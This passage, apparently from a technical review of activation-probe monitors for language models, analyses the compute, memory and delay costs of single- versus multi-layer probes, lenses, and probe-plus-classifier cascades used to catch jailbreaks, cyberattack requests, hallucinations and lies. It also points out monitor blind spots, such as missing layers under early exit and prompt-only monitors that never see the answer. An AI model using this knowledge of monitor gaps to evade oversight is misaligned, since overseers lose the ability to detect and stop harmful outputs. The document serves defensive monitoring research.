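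The shape of the curve helped most where the basic probe transferred badly. In the 34 combinations of training and test data where the probe's AUROC was below 0.70, a classifier on features of the curve scored 0.217 higher on average. In one case, which resembles the reversed directions in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a probe trained on one safety dataset with Gemma-4-12B had an AUROC of 0.307 on another. The curve classifier reached 0.802 without training on the second dataset, while reversing the probe's scores would have given 0.693.

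For harmful responses, the most useful features describe where the score ends up, such as its final value compared with its maximum. A simple reading at the end of the reasoning, after pooling, might therefore capture much of the gain. For mathematical errors, how erratically the score moves matters more. If lies resemble harmful responses, a monitor would need to store little more than the current score and its running maximum, but it would need a longer history if they resemble mathematical errors.

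## Compute, memory and delay

Most of the gains from reading several layers have been small, so whether they are worthwhile could depend on the added compute, memory and delay. These come from reading the activations, storing them, turning them into features, and running a classifier on those features. Llama-3.1-8B is a useful example because many of the studies used it. It has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, each normally stored in 16 bits, or two bytes.

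### Reading and storing

One hidden state takes up 8 KiB (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), so one token's states at all 32 layers take up 256 KiB. Storing every hidden state would take twice as much memory as the attention cache, which the model already keeps to avoid recomputing the keys and values of earlier tokens. The cache needs only 2,048 numbers per layer, or 128 KiB per token, because several attention heads share each key and value in this model.

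| Tokens | One layer | Attention cache | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 KiB | 128 KiB | 256 KiB |
| 1,000 | 7.8 MiB | 125 MiB | 250 MiB |
| 131,072 (the model's limit) | 1 GiB | 16 GiB | 32 GiB |

At the limit, the stored states would need about twice as much memory as the model's own weights.

Reading the hidden states adds little memory traffic. To generate one token for one user, the model has to read all 16 GB of its weights from memory, about 61,000 times as much data as the 256 KiB of hidden states. Copying the states to another device is more demanding, because a server that generates 10,000 tokens per second across all its users would have to move 2.6 GB per second.

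### When storage is avoidable

A linear probe over all the layers never needs the hidden states in one place, because its score is a sum with one term per layer:

w · [h(1), …, h(L)] + b = b + w(1) · h(1) + … + w(L) · h(L)

After each layer, the system computes one dot product and adds it to a running total, and the model can then overwrite the hidden state. The system stores one number per token instead of 131,072. If the operator has split a large model across several machines, each machine can send the total to the next along with the hidden state.

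The same method works for an average of single-layer probes and for any neural network that starts with a linear step. The network in Sentinel, the jailbreak detector, has 100 hidden units, so 100 running totals would replace its joined hidden states. Simple trajectory measures need a little more memory, because the system has to keep the previous layer's state to compute a step length, and also the previous update to compute the angle between two steps. Together these take 16 KiB for the token in progress, and the system can reuse the space at every layer.

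Some detectors do need stored hidden states. ICR Probe compares each update to a token's hidden state with the hidden states of earlier tokens at the same layer, so the system has to keep those states for the whole context. The probe also needs the attention weights, which fast attention software normally doesn't write to main memory.

The LSTM of Damirchi and colleagues needs storage for a different reason. It processes all of one token's updates before starting on the next token. The language model works in the same order during generation, but it processes a prompt by taking all the tokens through layer 1, then all of them through layer 2, and so on. The LSTM can't start on the second token until the first has reached the top layer, so the system has to store the updates for the whole prompt, or for one chunk of it at a time.

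Compression makes storage much less of a problem. CLAP, the hallucination detector that uses attention across layers, shrinks each hidden state to 128 numbers. The states from all 32 layers then fit into 8 KiB, the same space as one uncompressed hidden state. This compression takes about 34 million operations per token, or 0.2% of the forward pass.

### Counting operations

A dot product of two vectors with 4,096 numbers each takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or about 8,192 operations. A forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token, or about 16 billion for Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the part of attention that grows with text length. The table shows what different monitors would add if they ran at every token.

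| Monitor | Extra operations per token | Share of the forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, one layer | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| Linear probe, all 32 layers | 0.26 million | 0.0016% |
| Lens for four answer letters, 31 extra layers | 1.0 million | 0.006% |
| LSTM of Damirchi and colleagues, all layers | 305 million | 1.9% |
| Full-vocabulary lens, 8 extra layers | 8.4 billion | 52% |
| Full-vocabulary lens, 31 extra layers | 32.6 billion | 203% |

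Linear probes take so little compute that saving it is no reason to prefer one layer to 32. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point with a 46-layer model, where a linear probe on all layers takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate text classifier with four billion parameters.

A lens takes far more compute because it calculates one dot product for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, or 1.05 billion operations per layer. The model already does this at the last layer, but doing it at the other 31 takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, which triples the total. A tuned lens adds only 3% to the lens's arithmetic but needs about 1 GB of extra weights. TriLens takes three readings per layer, so running it at every token would take about six times as much compute as the forward pass.

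These counts overstate the delay when a server has few users, because most of the time then goes to reading weights from memory rather than to arithmetic. The system could hold the current token's 32 states until the pass ends and multiply them all by the output matrix together, reading the matrix only once. On a busy server, or with a long prompt, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so this saves much less time.

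The best way to make a lens cheaper is to ask it for less. If a monitor only needs to know which of two answers is ahead, it can skip the rest of the vocabulary:

log p(a) − log p(b) = (w(a) − w(b)) · norm(h)

where w(a) and w(b) are the rows of the output matrix for the two tokens. Apart from the rescaling, this is a linear probe with weights taken from the model, and it costs about as much as one. The drawback is that the operator has to know the candidate answers in advance, and the monitor can't measure entropy or notice a prediction that isn't on the list. For open-ended text, the operator could instead apply the full lens at a few layers, or only at some tokens. Reading one token in 20 would reduce the cost of all 31 extra layers to about 10% of the forward pass.

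### What the published timings include

Researchers have published several running times, but they measured different things.

| Method | Reported time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM on updates, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.5 ms, beside a 64 ms forward pass | The LSTM, run as a separate step on all layers and tokens |
| Sentinel, Qwen2.5-72B | About 50 ms per prompt | No breakdown; reads the last token at a few selected layers |
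| LayerMix, 7B models | About 35 seconds, once | Choosing and fitting the probes on 5,000 examples |
| Single-layer probe, Llama-3.3-70B | 111 ms per prompt | Everything after loading saved hidden states |
| Difference probe, Llama-3.3-70B | 1,191 ms per prompt | Everything after loading saved hidden states |

The LSTM's measured overhead is 16%, about eight times its share of the arithmetic, probably because it must run its steps in sequence. A 50-token text takes 1,600 steps, while the language model processes all 50 tokens in parallel. Damirchi and colleagues expect the overhead to become negligible if the classifier runs inside the model's layers. That is plausible during generation, when the LSTM could process one layer's update while the model computes the next, but a bidirectional LSTM couldn't do this.

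Arithmetic can't account for most of Sentinel's 50 ms either. Even with eight layers of 8,192 numbers each, its classifier needs about 13 million operations, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Qwen2.5-72B needs for a single token. The rest of the time is probably data transfer and software overhead. Liu and colleagues also report that the one-time setup for this model took 8.4 minutes to extract the training activations, 10.8 minutes to train the classifiers, and 6.1 GB of storage. Training takes a lot of memory because the researchers need every layer to decide which ones to keep. The monitor then needs only the chosen layers.

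Scoring every layer for LayerMix took Lee and colleagues 30 seconds, and training the final five probes took 5 seconds. These times probably exclude the forward passes that produced the hidden states, since 5,000 passes at 64 ms each would take more than five minutes without batching. In use, the method adds five dot products for each answer it scores.

### The tenfold gap in PARALLAX

Hussain and Kantarcioglu report the timings that seem to count most against multi-layer monitors. Their single-layer probe took 111 ms per prompt and used 635 MB of memory. A probe on three concatenated layers took 541 ms and used 2,539 MB, and the difference probe on four layers took 1,191 ms and used 4,243 MB.

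The arithmetic can't explain these times. The single-layer probe computes one dot product of 8,192 numbers, or about 16,000 operations. The difference probe has 49,164 features, but its six differences are linear combinations of four states, so after training the operator can merge their weights into four vectors. The remaining features, six cosines and six lengths, require ten more dot products, for a total of 14, or about 0.23 million operations. Either calculation should take well under a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

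The memory figures suggest another explanation, that the reported overhead may include fitting the classifier to the whole dataset. One prompt's 49,164 features take up less than 0.4 MB even at 64 bits per number, so 4,243 MB is more than 10,000 times what they need. It is about right for several copies of the features of all 1,634 TruthfulQA examples, which a program might hold while fitting a classifier. Multiplied by 1,634, the times also come to plausible totals for fitting logistic regressions with cross-validation, about 3 minutes for the single-layer probe and 32 minutes for the difference probe. This is an inference, since Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the figures as test-time overhead, but the gap almost certainly comes from the implementation or the way they measured it.

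The paper reports 15.6 seconds for loading the hidden states and 9.6 ms per prompt for extracting them. These seem to be the same measurement, since 15.6 seconds divided by 1,634 prompts is 9.5 ms. One table describes it as loading from disk, so the 9.6 ms is not the time a 70-billion-parameter model needs to process a prompt.

Some methods would be slow even with better code. SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with ten others that the model has to generate, which takes about ten minutes of GPU time per prompt on a 70B model, according to Hussain and Kantarcioglu. Monitoring four layers instead of one adds a trivial amount of time by comparison.

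### What production systems chose

Two companies have described probes that they built for live traffic in detail, and they made opposite choices about layers.

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic use a linear probe on the concatenated activations of every layer, and their ablation is the best evidence for reading every layer in practice. They tested probes with different numbers of layers on about 7,000 jailbreak attempts from human testers, with each threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The all-layer probe missed the fewest attacks, about 1.4%. Unlike most comparisons in this field, this one measures missed attacks at a realistic false-alarm rate. But it varies only the number of layers, so it doesn't test whether their order matters or whether an average of single-layer probes would have done as well.

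The probe is the first stage of a cascade. It scores every exchange as the model writes, and when the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe slightly more weight than the classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The table compares the system with three earlier designs and shows compute relative to the first row.

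| Design | Relative compute | Live traffic flagged for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 is a percentage of the compute used by the old classifiers, not of the compute used to run the model. The original version of those classifiers added 23% to the model's compute, so if the version in the table added about the same, the new system adds roughly 0.8%.

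In the table, the new design refuses slightly more requests than either of the two designs just before it. The paper's introduction instead compares the new design's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for the original system. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be below 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

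In a cascade like this, the number of layers has almost no direct effect on cost. Nearly all the money goes on the second stage:

cost per token = cost of probe + (share escalated × cost of classifier)

The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic. Suppose the text classifier needs 8 billion operations per token. If reading more layers made the probe accurate enough to escalate 5% instead, this would save an average of 40 million operations per token, about 150 times as many as an all-layer linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B needs. So even a small gain in accuracy would save more computation than reading the extra layers requires.

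Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used activations from a single middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They report no experiment to justify using a single layer, and they list the lack of a comparison with all-layer probes as a limitation. They focused instead on how to combine information across tokens, since Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe averaged over the tokens missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, while a probe that takes the highest score over short windows of tokens missed 3%.

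Memory may be one reason for using a single layer. Kramár and colleagues preferred to load all the training activations once, but those from long prompts did not fit in the accelerators' memory. Moving them in and out raised the cost of training by a factor of 22. At Llama-3.1-8B's width, one layer of a million-token prompt takes about 8 GB and all 32 layers about 260 GB, so a team that saved every layer would hit the same limit with prompts 1/32 as long. This problem arises only in training, because at run time even their more elaborate probes can process tokens one at a time. A probe that takes a maximum has to keep one number per head, and an attention probe can keep two running sums per head, one of the weights and one of the weighted scores.

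The Gemini probes also work best in a cascade. The system uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low and sends the request to a language model otherwise. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model.

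### When a monitor can intervene

A monitor that needs the last layer can't raise an alarm until the forward pass ends, while one that reads only layer 16 of 32 can do so about halfway through. This advantage is small during generation. The operator can hold back each token from the user until an all-layer monitor has scored it. Stopping early saves half a pass for one token, and on a server that processes many requests together, the pass has to continue for the others anyway.

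Monitoring early layers saves more when the prompt is long, because half of its processing can take a noticeable time. But the saving applies only to prompts that the monitor stops. If it stopped 1 in 2,000 prompts halfway through processing, the operator would save 0.025% of the compute spent on prompts of average length.

Smoothing over tokens causes a longer delay than waiting for the last layer. An exponential moving average updates its score with each new token:

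s(t) = α × z(t) + (1 − α) × s(t−1)

where z(t) is the probe's score for the current token and α sets how quickly the average responds. If z jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average reaches 1 − (1 − α)^k after k tokens. With α = 0.5, the value Kramár and colleagues used for one of their baselines, it passes 0.85 after three tokens. With α = 0.12, which roughly matches the 16-token window that Cunningham and colleagues used in training, it takes six tokens to pass 0.5. Six tokens are six full passes, twelve times the delay that reading only the lower half of the model would save.

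The tokens a monitor reads also determine which kinds of intervention are possible. Sentinel, HalluTracer and the Gemini probes read only the prompt, so they can block a request before the model answers but can't check the answer itself. LayerMix and the difference probe score a finished answer, which an operator can withhold or regenerate. The probe in Anthropic's cascade runs throughout and can stop an answer partway.

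A monitor for an agent needs to finish its check before an action takes effect. Once the model has written a command, all the layers are available for every token of it, so waiting for the last layer does not delay a check made before the command runs. Hollinsworth and colleagues score each step after the tool call, by adding a question about the model's actions and comparing two replies. In their evaluation, the transcript already includes the tool's result by then, so an operator would have to ask the question earlier to prevent the action. The question and replies also account for most of the method's computation. If they add 30 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 480 billion operations to process them, nearly two million times as many as an all-layer linear probe needs per token.

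When a token exits early, the model never computes the upper part of its trajectory. If the token leaves at layer 20, a probe at layer 16 works as usual, but one at layer 24 has no input. Systems that fill the gap by copying the exit state upwards make the problem worse for trajectory monitors, because every update above layer 20 is then exactly zero. This pattern would be missing from the training data of a detector trained on complete passes, and a detector retrained on early-exit passes might simply learn where tokens exit, which mostly reflects how predictable they are. It is safest to read only layers below the earliest possible exit.

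The draft-and-check version of early exit avoids most of this, because every token has passed through the whole model by the time the system accepts it. A trajectory monitor can score each accepted token before the user sees it, as long as the system saves the lower-layer states or running totals from the draft.
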